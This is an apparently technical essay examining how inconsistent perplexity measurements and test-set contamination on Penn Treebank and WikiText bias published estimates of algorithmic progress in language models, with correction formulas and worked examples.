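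The score on cleaned text better measures how well a web-trained model predicts English. Uncleaned text makes newer models look worse, and mixing the two kinds of score in one dataset adds noise. The word "detokenizer" or a description of preprocessing in a paper or its code can show whether the text was cleaned. The label "raw" on a WikiText file doesn't show this, because that version restores the rare words but keeps the artificial spacing.

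### Models that adapt or look things up

Some models are tested with a cache, which stores recent words and raises their probability. This improves predictions because names and topics recur within an article. A cache cut the perplexity of the plain LSTM from 2016 on WikiText-103 by 16 percent, from 48.7 to 40.8. Baevski and Auli's table of earlier results lists only the 40.8 and doesn't mention the cache, so anyone who copied the figure from there would record a plain LSTM as much better than it was.

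Other models search a store of text for similar passages. *Train Short, Test Long* lists a score of 15.79 on WikiText-103 for one of these, kNN-LM, against 18.70 for Baevski and Auli's model, which has the same number of parameters. The reduction is again 16 percent. A third kind keeps training on the test text, updating its weights on each passage after predicting it. The model in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) is similar. It updates a special set of weights after reading a document and before answering a question. That paper reports perplexity on the answer tokens only, so its scores shouldn't be compared with perplexities for whole texts.

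These methods are legitimate as long as each prediction uses only text that came before it, but the regression does not account for a store of text or for learning during the test. Ho and colleagues exclude models that use caches or look up stored text, but their list does not mention models that keep learning during the test. They expect such adaptation to act mostly as noise, which is plausible because Mikolov and colleagues were already using the technique on Penn Treebank in 2011.

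Transformer-XL uses a different kind of cache, which stores the network's hidden states from the previous window so that the next window can use them. This lengthens the context and is no reason to exclude the model.

### What to record and when to exclude a score

Biderman and colleagues advise against copying results from other papers unless the same code produced them. Researchers studying ten years of published scores can't follow that advice, but they can record how each test worked.

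| Record | If the paper doesn't say |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test, and whether the score is a copy | Trace it to the paper that first reported it |
| Window length in training and in the test | Check the released code or model settings |
| Stride, or the minimum context per token | Keep the score, mark it "unknown", and run the analysis with and without such scores |
| Whether windows run across document boundaries | Mark it "unknown" |
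| Version of the test file, and any clean-up | For a web-trained model, treat it like an unknown stride |
| Cache, retrieval or learning during the test | Look for a separate score without it |
| Which tokens count towards the score | Assume all of them only if the paper calls it a score for the whole test set |

We include an entry on document boundaries because joining documents in one window lets a model use information from one document to predict the next, as Magnusson and colleagues explain.

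An unknown stride alone doesn't justify excluding a score. In Baevski and Auli's tests, the choice of stride changed perplexity by about 3 percent with windows of 2,000 tokens or more. The difference can be 7 to 15 percent with 512-token windows or when a web-trained model is tested on uncleaned text, so the separate analysis is most important for those scores.

Exclude a score if:

- the only available figure includes a cache, retrieval or learning during the test;
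- it covers only some of the tokens, such as the answers to questions;
- the clean-up removed information that the model should have had to predict;
- the test used windows longer than the model can handle (the sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens went from 20.05 to 406 when the windows grew to 15,512);
- it is a copy, and the original paper gives a different figure or can't be found.

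## Checking whether the test text was in the training data

A carefully run test can still give a misleading perplexity if the training data was too close to the test text. Training data can lower perplexity in three ways:

- It can contain the test passages themselves, which the model may then memorize.
- It can contain near copies, such as a web page that quotes a passage or changes a few words of it.
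- It can contain other text of the same kind. A model trained on thousands of Wikipedia articles has learned how such articles open, give dates and describe battles or albums, even if none of those articles is in the test.

A training set is contaminated if it contains test passages or near copies of them. Similar text doesn't count as contamination, but it makes scores hard to compare if only some of the models trained on it. A large web-era training set usually contains WikiText test passages, near copies and similar text, because it tends to include Wikipedia and many other websites copy from Wikipedia.

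A simple formula gives an upper limit on the effect of memorized text. If a model predicts a fraction c of the test tokens perfectly and has a perplexity of P on the rest, its overall perplexity is P^(1 − c). WikiText has 60 test articles. If P is 20 and the articles are equally long, memorizing one of them lowers the perplexity to 19.0, and memorizing six lowers it to 14.8.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

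*Better language models*, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, presents training on broad data instead of benchmark training sets as an advantage. GPT-2 outperformed models trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books, even though it didn't use their training sets.

Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's training data from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, totaling 40 gigabytes of text. They removed every Wikipedia page because many tests draw on Wikipedia. They then measured what percentage of the eight-word sequences in each benchmark's test set also occurred in GPT-2's training data, and what percentage occurred in the benchmark's own training set.

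| Test set | Overlap with its own training set | Overlap with GPT-2's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |

The WikiText-103 test set overlaps nearly four times as much with its own training set as with GPT-2's training data. One of the 60 test articles is also in the training set, and Wikipedia's editors reuse paragraphs across related articles, such as those on battles of the Korean War. Models trained on WikiText-103 have therefore always seen a small amount of the test text during training.

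GPT-3's developers tried to remove all test text from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the four Wikipedia-based tests from the GPT-2 paper were almost entirely in the training data. The developers dropped those tests and kept Penn Treebank, which they considered unaffected because of its age. Age makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, since newspaper archives and copies of benchmark files can go online at any time.

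Other developers kept reporting WikiText scores. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) gives WikiText-103 perplexities for three related models but notes that all three had trained on Wikipedia articles, so it adds results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The WikiText scores can still show whether further training on Chinese damaged a model's English, because all three models had the same kind of exposure to Wikipedia, but they are much less suitable for comparison with an LSTM from 2016.

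### Copies outside Wikipedia

Removing the test articles from the Wikipedia training data doesn't remove the copies on other websites. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* with RETRO, a model that looks up related passages in a text database as it predicts. They took the WikiText-103 validation and test articles out of their Wikipedia data and also removed any training document whose similarity to a test document was 0.8 or higher. Similarity is the number of 13-token sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them.

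This rule can miss a complete copy. Suppose a test article has 1,000 different sequences, and a web page reproduces the whole article and adds comments with another 1,000. The two documents share 1,000 sequences out of 2,000, so their similarity is 0.5 and the page stays in the data.

Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to an ordinary transformer trained on WikiText-103 and tested it with several databases. These included C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, and MassiveText, their own mixture of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code.

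| Database | Tokens (billions) | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.53 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 18.46 | 18.97 |
| MassiveText, 1% sample | 18 | 18.92 | 20.33 |
| C4 | 174 | 12.87 | 10.23 |
| MassiveText, 10% sample | 179 | 13.54 | 14.95 |
| MassiveText, all | 1,792 | 3.21 | 3.92 |

Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the very low scores with the full database partly to overlap that their filter missed. The table supports this. Going from 1 to 10 percent of MassiveText lowered test perplexity by about a quarter, and going from 10 to 100 percent lowered it by almost three-quarters. A page that copies a test article is certain to be in the full database but has a one-in-ten chance of being in a 10 percent sample. C4 is also the only database that gives a better score on the test set than on the validation set, which suggests that it contains copies of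 particular test articles.

Ho and colleagues exclude models that retrieve text, so RETRO's own scores are not in their analysis. But Borgeaud and colleagues also measured how contamination affects ordinary transformers:

1. They cut the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens.
2. For each chunk, they found the ten most similar passages in the training data.
3. They found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of these passages and divided its length by the length of the chunk. A run of 16 tokens in a chunk of 64 gives an overlap of 0.25.
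4. They calculated bits per byte using only the chunks below a given overlap, and repeated this for higher and higher limits.

On WikiText-103, loss fell as the evaluation included chunks that overlapped more with the training data. The drop was steeper for RETRO than for the ordinary transformers. Some of it may not come from memorization, because stock phrases are easy to predict and also likely to appear in the training data.

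RETRO still outperformed the ordinary transformers on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest training passage. It also did better on Wikipedia articles that editors added or heavily revised in September 2021, months after the researchers collected their training data. Retrieval therefore does help, but the WikiText-103 score of 3.92 greatly overstates how much.

### How much similar text helps

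The usual evidence on similar text comes from *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). The Pile is a training corpus with 22 sources, including Wikipedia, books, academic papers and computer code. The researchers compared it with a raw sample of web pages and with CC-100, a web corpus filtered with a model trained on Wikipedia. They cut each corpus to about 40 gigabytes, removed text that shared a 13-word sequence with the test sets, and trained a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters on each.

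| Training data | WikiText, perplexity per token | LAMBADA, perplexity | Wikipedia pages held out from the Pile, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 5.59 | 12.78 | 0.896 |
| CC-100 | 8.27 | 11.78 | 1.181 |
| Raw web pages | 11.75 | 19.84 | 1.025 |

Ho and colleagues attribute the fall from 8.27 to 5.59 to the inclusion of Wikipedia and other high-quality data. But the comparison is between two separate corpora, which also differ in many other ways. Since the filter should have removed most exact copies, similar text is a natural explanation for much of the gap. The LAMBADA results fit this explanation, because the Pile model did slightly worse there than the CC-100 model and so was not better at everything. However, the filter would have missed near copies with a word changed every dozen words or so.

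The figure of 5.59 is a doubtful estimate of the size of the effect. The raw-web model predicted the Pile's Wikipedia pages better than the CC-100 model did, but predicted WikiText much worse. Both tests consist of Wikipedia articles, so something other than resemblance to Wikipedia must have affected at least one of the scores.

The per-token perplexity of 5.59 is also surprisingly low. At 1.10 to 1.19 tokens per word, it converts to a word-level perplexity of 6.6 to 7.8. The largest GPT-2, which has slightly more parameters than the Pile model and was also trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, scored 17.48. Chinchilla scored 7.16 with more than fifty times as many parameters as the Pile model. Training on similar text seems unlikely to make up for such a difference in size on its own. Near copies of the test text in the training data, or a different way of calculating the score, may explain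 part of the result.

Other figures in the same paper give a more believable estimate. Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which was trained without Wikipedia, on the Pile's held-out Wikipedia pages. The largest version scored 0.966 bits per byte, while a Pile model of similar size that was trained with Wikipedia scored 0.896, a 7 percent lower loss. The same percentage reduction in loss would lower GPT-2's WikiText-103 perplexity by 19 percent, from 17.48 to about 14.2. That is roughly the improvement Ho and colleagues attribute to two years of better algorithms.

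This estimate is also rough. The two training sets differ in more than Wikipedia, and Gao and colleagues warn that some documents may appear in both the training and test parts of the Pile.

### Searching for shared word sequences

The most common way to detect contamination is to look for word sequences that the test and training data share. Radford and colleagues did this for GPT-2 in three steps:

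1. They converted both texts to lower-case words without punctuation.
2. They recorded every eight-word sequence in the training data in a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set of strings. A lookup in a Bloom filter never misses a string that is in the set, but occasionally reports one that isn't.
3. They looked up every eight-word sequence in the test set and calculated the percentage of matches.

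This method can miss a near copy when only a few words have changed. The test text "the water is blue where it is deep" contains five sequences of four words. If a training page has "the water is blue where it is shallow", four of the five match. If it has "the water is green where it is deep", only one does, although each page differs from the test text by one word. Shorter sequences catch more near copies but also match more ordinary phrases. The GPT-3 paper used 13-word sequences, which produce fewer chance matches but are more easily broken by small changes.

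The unknown-word symbol causes a similar problem in these benchmarks. It makes up 4.8 percent of Penn Treebank's tokens. If it were spread randomly through the text, about a third of eight-word sequences and nearly half of 13-word sequences would contain it, and none of those could match the original newspaper article. Sequences with the letter N in place of a number couldn't match either. The measured overlap of 0.88 percent between Penn Treebank and GPT-2's training data is therefore probably too low.

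The WikiText results suggest that unknown-word symbols hide some of the overlap. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, but the measured overlap with GPT-2's training data was 1.63 percent for WikiText-2 and 2.42 percent for WikiText-103, which has far fewer of these symbols. A fairer check would search the training data for the original text of the articles instead of the processed version.

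An overlap percentage also doesn't measure how much the overlap changed the score. To estimate that, GPT-3's developers removed every test example that shared a 13-word sequence with the training data, then compared the model's score on the remaining "clean" examples with its score on the full test. The two scores were nearly equal for most benchmarks, even though the method flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks.

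*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* acknowledges that the clean examples might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorization. The method also fails if almost nothing is clean, as with the Wikipedia tests.

The encouraging results for other benchmarks do not apply to perplexity. In three reading tests, the method flagged more than 90 percent of the examples, but in the cases the developers inspected, the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. The model therefore could not have memorized the answers in those cases. A perplexity test scores a model on how well it predicts the passage itself, so memorizing the passage would improve the score.

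### Testing on newer text

Text written after a model's training data was complete can't have been in that data. This makes it possible to check models whose developers keep their training data secret, for which a search for shared sequences is impossible. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the latest date on which anyone added text to the training data of any model in the comparison.
2. Collect text of the same kind as the old test from after that date, and discard anything that closely matches older text.
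3. Test all the models on both the old and the new text, with the same procedure.
4. Compare the gaps between models, not the scores themselves, because the new text may be easier or harder to predict.

Suppose model A has a perplexity of 15 on WikiText and model B has 20, so A's is 25 percent lower. On new Wikipedia articles, A has 18 and B has 20, so the difference shrinks to 10 percent. Training on similar text should help A about equally on both tests, because both consist of Wikipedia articles. The smaller difference on new articles therefore suggests that A's training data included some of the WikiText test text.

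This evidence isn't conclusive, since new articles also cover new people and events, which puts a model with older training data at a disadvantage. A new Wikipedia article can also repeat text that has been online for years, so Borgeaud and colleagues removed by hand new articles that overlapped strongly with the training data.

Researchers can't use newer text to correct a published score unless they can still run the model, and for many of the recurrent networks in a historical dataset they can't.

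### Removing test text before training

It is safer to remove the test text before training. Magnusson and colleagues did this for the six models they trained for their benchmark, Paloma:

1. They recorded every paragraph of the test data in a Bloom filter.
2. They looked up each paragraph of the training data, skipping those with fewer than 13 words or other units, and those made up only of punctuation, spaces and emoji.
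3. If any paragraph matched, they removed the entire document that contained it.

The method is fast enough to run on trillions of tokens because it looks up each paragraph once instead of comparing it with every test paragraph. The share of documents removed ranged from 0.002 percent for one web corpus to 2.753 percent for the Pile. These shares are a poor guide to how much of the test text had leaked, because even 0.01 percent of a corpus of 100 million documents is 10,000 documents, far more than the 60 articles in WikiText's test set.

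A single changed character prevents a match, so near copies remain in the training data. This is a real weakness. Magnusson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which near duplicates in the training data lowered perplexity on the duplicated documents by several points. A paragraph with WikiText's artificial spacing also won't match the same paragraph on an ordinary web page, so the filter should include the original articles as well.

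Magnusson and colleagues didn't filter computer code, where short lines often repeat by chance. They also point out that their method tends to remove long, often-quoted documents, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Removing such documents is acceptable for a controlled experiment but not for a model that people will use.

All these tests of detection methods date from 2019 to 2023. They don't show how well the methods work on the much larger training sets of current models.

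### Is the effect on estimated progress minor?

Ho and colleagues expect the effect to be minor because they believe most of their models trained on large outside corpora. Most of them probably didn't, since only 103 of the 230 models are transformers. A majority would be 116, so even if every transformer had trained on outside text, at least 13 of the other models, mostly recurrent networks, would have had to as well. Some of the transformers didn't, including Baevski and Auli's, which trained on WikiText-103 itself.

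The dataset Ho and colleagues released should make it possible to settle the question, because it records the size of each model's training data. Anyone can count the models whose training data matches one of the three benchmark training sets in size. That count would miss models trained first on outside text and then on the benchmark's training set, because Ho and colleagues generally record both amounts. These models need a separate label because they benefit from both broad training and familiarity with the benchmark.

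Ho and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the transformers. This is a partial check on the effect of outside training data, since most of the remaining models probably trained on the benchmarks themselves. The central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, close to the main result of 8.4. But the 95% interval, from −30.6 to 34.8 months, is too wide to show that the effect is small. It includes negative doubling times, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

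They call the direction of the bias "somewhat ambiguous". Considering the two corpora and the different kinds of training data separately makes the direction clearer.

| Training data | Advantage on Penn Treebank | Advantage on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own training set | Same newspaper and same formatting | Same kind of article and same formatting; for WikiText-103, also one test article |
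| Web pages without Wikipedia (GPT-2) | Little | Little, apart from copies on other sites |
| Web pages and Wikipedia (most later models) | Little | Similar articles, and probably the test articles themselves |

The regression accounts for the amount of training data, but not for how useful each token was for the test. Early models trained only on text with the same source and formatting as the test, while such text was only a small share of later models' training data. English Wikipedia, for instance, makes up about 1.5 percent of the Pile, even though the Pile repeats it three times. On Penn Treebank, newer models therefore look worse for their amount of data than they would if they had trained on matching text, so the year coefficients understate progress.

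On WikiText, the bias in measured progress changes direction over time. GPT-2 lacked the advantage that earlier models had from training on text similar to the test set, which hides some of the progress up to 2019. Later models regained part of this advantage and probably trained on the test articles too, so comparing GPT-2 with them exaggerates progress.

Ho and colleagues expect only a few models to have unusually poor WikiText scores, from the period after developers moved to web text but before most of them included Wikipedia. A temporary problem like that would have little effect on a long trend. But contamination from the test articles would lower the perplexity of nearly all later models, and a regression on publication date would attribute some of that drop to better algorithms.

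The change in training data also biases the data exponent β. A billion tokens of miscellaneous web text should improve WikiText predictions less than a billion tokens of Wikipedia. The fitted β therefore tends to be smaller, which raises the estimated rate of progress. This can offset or outweigh the understatement in the year coefficients, so the sign of the total bias is uncertain.

Contamination seems to lower the loss only slightly when a model trains on a test passage once, and large models often train on a passage only once or a few times. GPT-2 predicted its training text and held-out text about equally well, and GPT-3 showed only a small gap. Wikipedia is a bigger concern because developers often repeat it during training and other websites copy it, so a model may train on the same test passage many times.

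To keep these effects apart, anyone building a dataset of scores should record the following for each model:

- whether it trained on the benchmark's own training set, on outside text, or on both;
- whether the outside text included Wikipedia, and how many times training repeated it;
- whether the developers removed the test articles, and whether they also searched for copies on other websites;
- the date of the most recent training text.

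If a paper doesn't say whether its web data included Wikipedia, it is safer to assume that it did for models after GPT-2. The analyst can then fit a separate regression for each type of training data, or add a term for each type to the full equation. A term for models trained on Wikipedia should apply only to their WikiText scores, because Wikipedia gives them no comparable advantage on Penn Treebank.

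## Calculating how measurement errors change the estimated rate

A 20 percent error in perplexity can leave the estimated rate of progress unchanged or shift it by many months, depending more on which models have the error than on how large it is. The regression counts a fall in loss as algorithmic progress only if the fall correlates with publication date and not with model size, training data or corpus.

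### Patterns of error

In linear regression, a simple rule gives the effect of any error. Replace the recorded losses with their errors and run the same regression again. The coefficients that come out are the amounts by which the original coefficients are wrong. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted isn't linear, because it adds two terms. But nearly all the measured progress appears in the data term, which becomes linear when taken alone and in logarithms:

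ln L = ln B − β · ln D − b · t + error

The rule is therefore a reasonable approximation. It gives these results:

| How the recorded losses are wrong | Where the error goes | Estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Scatter around the fit | About right on average, with a wider interval |
| By the same percentage for every model on a corpus | That corpus's constant | Unchanged |
| Too low from a certain year onwards | Mostly the year coefficients | Too short |
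| Too low by a little more each year | The year coefficients | Too short |
| Too low for larger models, whatever their date | The scaling exponents | Too long |
| Too low for models that are both later and larger | Year coefficients and exponents | Too short or too long |

If differences in testing add random errors of 0.1 nats, or about 10 percent of perplexity, removing them would narrow the intervals by only about a tenth. The preferred equation's predictions of a held-out model's loss are typically off by about 0.22 nats. The squares of independent errors add, so removing the testing errors would reduce the typical error to √(0.22² − 0.1²), or about 0.196 nats.

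Random mistakes in the recorded dataset sizes distort the estimate more, because they make the fitted β too small and the estimated rate is calculated by dividing by β. Suppose models from the same year differ in dataset size with a standard deviation of 3 in natural logarithms (a factor of 20), and recording mistakes have a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of 2.7). The fitted β is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of its true value, which overstates progress by at least 11 percent. The overstatement is larger if datasets also grew over time, because the year coefficient then includes part of the effect of dataset size.

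### Steady drift

Suppose recorded loss falls by g nats a year from what looks like better algorithms, and m nats of that fall come from changes in measurement. If the scaling exponents stay fixed, the estimated growth in effective compute is proportional to the yearly fall in loss. The true growth is then only (g − m)/g of the estimate, so the doubling time has to be longer by the inverse of that fraction:

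corrected doubling time = T × g / (g − m)

Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10 percent, so g is 0.105 nats. The table gives the formula's results for both versions of their main estimate.

| Yearly change in perplexity from measurement alone | Corrected from 8.4 months | Corrected from 6.1 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% higher | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| None | 8.4 | 6.1 |
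| 1% lower | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| 2% lower | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 3% lower | 11.8 | 8.6 |
| 5% lower | 16.4 | 11.9 |

The correction grows faster than the drift because the drift is subtracted in the denominator, but a small drift still changes the estimate only slightly. Drift would have to lower perplexity by about 4 percent every year, or 38 percent over 11 years, to move the estimate from 8.4 months to 14.3, the top of the preprint's interval.

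The value of g is uncertain. The preprint's coefficients imply a yearly fall of about 0.10 nats on Penn Treebank and 0.09 on WikiText-103, but only for a model as small as the smallest in the dataset. Both terms of the equation shrink as models grow, so the yearly gain does too. A WikiText-103 model with 10,000 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much data would have a perplexity of about 20 and a yearly gain of 0.064 nats, or 6 percent. The same drift in nats would therefore account for a larger share of the apparent progress among recent models.

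### One-time steps

Some errors arrive all at once, as when a field starts averaging the loss over subword tokens instead of words. A regression on publication date spreads such a step over the whole period. If h is the size of the step in nats, f is the fraction of the period before it, W is the length of the period in years, and models are spread evenly over time, the step adds a yearly slope of

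m = 6 · h · f · (1 − f) / W

The slope is steepest when the step falls in the middle of the period. The fitted line then rises by one and a half times the size of the step, so its slope is 1.5h/W, where h is the size of the step and W is the number of years. A step close to either end has much less effect because few models lie on one side of it.

Take the 30 percent fall in perplexity that Ho and colleagues cite for the change from words to subwords. It equals 0.357 nats. If it happened midway through 11 years, the calculation is:

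1. m = 6 × 0.357 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 11 = 0.049 nats a year.
2. The remaining yearly fall is 0.105 − 0.049 = 0.056 nats.
3. The corrected doubling time is 8.4 × 0.105 / 0.056, or about 15.6 months with unrounded figures.

The same step would lengthen the revised estimate from 6.1 months to 11.3.

This is an illustrative extreme. It assumes that every later score has the error and that model size and training data explain none of it. If only some of the later scores have it, and these are scattered among the rest, the added slope shrinks in proportion:

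| Share of later scores that are 30% too low | Corrected from 8.4 months |
|---|---|
| All | 15.6 |
| Half | 10.9 |
| A quarter | 9.5 |
| A tenth | 8.8 |

A smaller g raises these figures. At a perplexity of 20, averaging over tokens lowers the score by 24 percent instead of 30, assuming 1.10 tokens per word. A step of that size in every later score gives 13 months if g is 0.105, and 20 months if g is 0.064 nats, the value the coefficients imply at that perplexity.

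#### A more realistic case

A less extreme calculation applies the error only to the 25 models that Ho and colleagues tested themselves. It is unclear whether those scores are averages over words or over tokens. Suppose they are over tokens, and that all 25 models belong to the later half of an evenly spread set of 231, making up 22 percent of that half. A 24 percent error in their perplexities would then change the corrected doubling time to 9.1 months. If the scores are averages over words, which is the simplest reading, this correction is zero.

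For the published version, Ho and colleagues classified every model by whether it had trained on the benchmark's training set, its test set, or both. About 13 percent had trained on both. If those models are all in the later half, and training on Wikipedia lowered their perplexity by 19 percent, the corrected doubling time is 9.0 months.

Applying both corrections raises the estimate from 8.4 to 9.8 months. This change is small compared with the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and errors that make newer models look worse would cancel some of it.

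### Errors that grow with model size

The drift and step formulas hold the scaling exponents fixed, but a real fit estimates them along with the other parameters. When an error varies with model or dataset size instead of date, the fitted exponents absorb it, which reverses the error's usual effect on the estimated rate.

Suppose every early model trained on a million tokens and every later one on a billion, and the later scores are averaged over tokens instead of words, with 1.10 tokens per word. This divides each later loss by 1.10, which lowers its logarithm by 0.095. Data grew by a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 in natural logarithms, so the regression can fit the whole error by adding 0.095/6.9 = 0.014 to β. With the preprint's coefficients, β rises from 0.040 to 0.054 and b stays at 0.036. If the parameter term doesn't change, the doubling time rises from 8.7 months to 11.4.

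The same mistake in units can therefore make progress look too fast or too slow. If the error correlates with the date, it shows up in the regression as better algorithms. If it correlates with dataset size, the regression overestimates the value of data, so each year's fall in loss appears equivalent to a smaller increase in data. In the real dataset, later models usually trained on more text, but most recent years included both small and large models, so the two effects are mixed.

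Changes in the overlap between test windows can bias the estimated rate in either direction. If less overlap became more common over time, regardless of model size, it would hide some progress. But if testers reduce the overlap only for larger models, the exponents come out too small and the estimated rate too fast. For instance, if this lowered β from 0.040 to 0.036, the estimated doubling time would fall from 8.7 months to 7.9.

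In a variant of the equation, Ho and colleagues added a multiplier for transformers, which lowered the transformers' loss by 4.6 percent (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0). If every transformer score were averaged over tokens instead of words, with 1.10 tokens per word, that alone would lower the loss by 9 percent. This suggests that at most about half of the transformer scores have the error, even if the architecture itself brought no improvement. This limit is rough because the other coefficients could have absorbed part of the error.

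With that multiplier included, the fitted coefficients imply a doubling time of 5.7 months, shorter than before, mainly because β dropped from 0.040 to 0.029. I would expect the opposite, since the multiplier should account for some of the progress and leave a slower yearly rate. The intervals around these coefficients are wide, so the exact figure means little, but the result shows that a correction to part of the dataset can change the exponents enough to outweigh its direct effect.

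Whitfill (2025) uses similar algebra in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* to address a separate problem. Developers may choose how much data to use based on how good their algorithms are, and more accurate scores would not fix the resulting bias.

### Errors in years of apparent progress

Dividing an error in nats by 0.105 converts it to the years of algorithmic progress that would change one model's score by the same amount. The error sizes below come from the earlier comparisons of units, tokenizers, test settings and training data.

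| Source of error | Difference in perplexity | Equivalent in years | When it appears | Effect on measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over subword tokens instead of words | 24–30% | 2.6–3.4 | With subword models, mostly from 2018 or 2019 | Too fast |
| Restoring rare words that older models did not have to predict | 4% on WikiText-103, 62% on Penn Treebank | 0.4–4.6 | With web-trained models | Too slow |
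| Overlapping the test windows | 3–7%, or 15% for GPT-2 | 0.3–0.7, or 1.6 | Common by 2021, but absent from the 25 tests by Ho and colleagues | Too fast, then too slow |
| Longer context | 1–6% a year | 0.1–0.6 for each year | Throughout | Too fast, if the gain is not real progress |
| Leaving artificial spacing in WikiText-103 | 13–22% | 1.3–2.4 | With web-trained models | Too slow |
| Training on Wikipedia before a WikiText test | 19–32% | 2.0–3.7 | Mostly after GPT-2 | Too fast |
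| Memorizing one to six of the 60 WikiText test articles | 5–26% | 0.5–2.8 | Mostly after GPT-2 | Too fast |

The figures for rare words assume that spelling out each one takes 10 nats. The figures for memorized articles come from a formula, not an experiment. The upper figure for Wikipedia comes from the doubtful comparison between the Pile and filtered web pages, so 19 percent is the better estimate. Errors in the unit are the largest of those with firm evidence, and they are the easiest to correct.

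Adding up the years would be a mistake because each error affects only some of the models, several shift the estimate in opposite directions, and some can't occur together. For example, a tester who scores a model on the standard file can't also have restored the rare words.

Context length is the only entry whose size Ho and colleagues give as a share of each year's progress. If all of that share were measurement error, the corrected doubling time would be 9.3 months for a share of 10 percent and 21 months for a share of 60 percent. The upper figure is an unlikely extreme, but it shows that how researchers treat context can matter as much as how they treat tokenizers.

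### The checks that Ho and colleagues made

Ho and colleagues conclude that inconsistent testing does not substantially undermine their results, partly because the doubling time changes little when they change the analysis. The table gives median doubling times in months, with 95% intervals for the preprint and 90% intervals for the published version, except for the last two published intervals, which are also 95%.

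| Analysis | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0–17.1) | 5.5 (2.6–11.8) |
| With an offset for each corpus | 8.8 (4.2–18.7) | 5.4 (2.4–10.8) |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 (2.9–13.8) | 4.5 (1.5–9.9) |
| Assuming the best split between parameters and data | 8.6 (4.5–14.5) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
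| Only models trained on the benchmark's training set and not its test set | – | 5.7 (1.7–12.6) |
| Counting repeated passes over the training data | 3.5 (1.4–20.9) | 3.0 (0.9–22.0) |
| Counting repeated passes at a declining value | 5.7 (1.7–28.0) | 3.4 (0.9–10.9) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these analyses use the same recorded losses. Only including the vocabulary term and excluding models trained on the test text address whether the scores are comparable.

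#### Vocabulary size

The vocabulary check adds γ · ln(vocabulary size) to the predicted loss. This term barely changes the doubling time, and in the preprint the equation that includes it predicts held-out models as well as the preferred equation does, with a mean squared error of 0.0486 for both. Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that differences in tokenization don't matter much in practice. They suggest the result may be because most models tested on the same corpus have vocabularies of similar size, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103.

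When nearly every model on a corpus has the same vocabulary size, the new term is nearly constant for that corpus, and the equation already has constants for each corpus. The check can therefore detect an effect of vocabulary size only through the few models with unusual vocabularies.

Those models don't help with the unit problem either. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, which is more than the standard Penn Treebank vocabulary but fewer than the one for WikiText-103. Averaging over tokens lowers the recorded loss on both corpora, but the vocabulary term has to move in opposite directions on the two. A γ large enough to explain a fall of 0.27 nats on WikiText-103 would predict a rise of 0.26 nats on Penn Treebank. A fit to both corpora would therefore tend to produce a γ near zero, even if every subword score were in the wrong unit.

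Labeling each score as per-word or per-token would be a much better test, because the regression could then estimate the same downward shift on every corpus. Vocabulary size can't replace that label, since it doesn't determine which unit a researcher used.

#### Models trained on the test text

Ho and colleagues checked the effect of training data more directly. They found that about 2 percent of their models had trained on neither the benchmark's training set nor its test set, and about 85 percent had trained on the training set alone. When they fitted the equation to only that 85 percent, the estimated doubling time was 5.7 months instead of 6.1.

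If contamination had exaggerated progress, removing the contaminated models should have lengthened the doubling time. It got slightly shorter, which is mildly reassuring. But by the calculation above, Wikipedia training in 13 percent of models would change the result by only about 8 percent, from 6.1 to 6.6 months. The refit's interval runs from 1.7 to 12.6 months, so noise could easily hide a shift of half a month.

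The 85 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' statement that most of their models trained on large outside corpora. Both could be true only if many of these models trained first on outside text and then on the benchmark's text.

#### The amount of training data

The largest changes in the table come from how repeated training text is counted, not from perplexity. Some older models were trained on the same text between 100 and 1,000 times. The preferred analysis counts that text once. Counting every pass lowers the preprint's median to 3.5 months.

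That figure leaves out about 90 models whose number of passes is unknown. When Ho and colleagues included those models and assumed a single pass for each, the median rose to 9.1 months. In the published version, the same assumption lowered it from 3.0 months to 1.7, with an interval that includes negative values. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of counting every pass equally, since repeated text brings diminishing returns. A re-analysis that corrects the scores but ignores how passes are counted could leave the larger source of uncertainty in place.

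### Is 10 percent a year too large to be an error?

Ho and colleagues also argue that a yearly fall of 10 percent in perplexity is much larger than changes in testing could plausibly explain. This is a good answer to the claim that the progress is entirely an artifact. At that rate, perplexity falls by 69 percent, or 1.16 nats, over eleven years, and no single error in the table is nearly that large. Most of the larger errors affect only some models, and a few make progress look smaller than it was.

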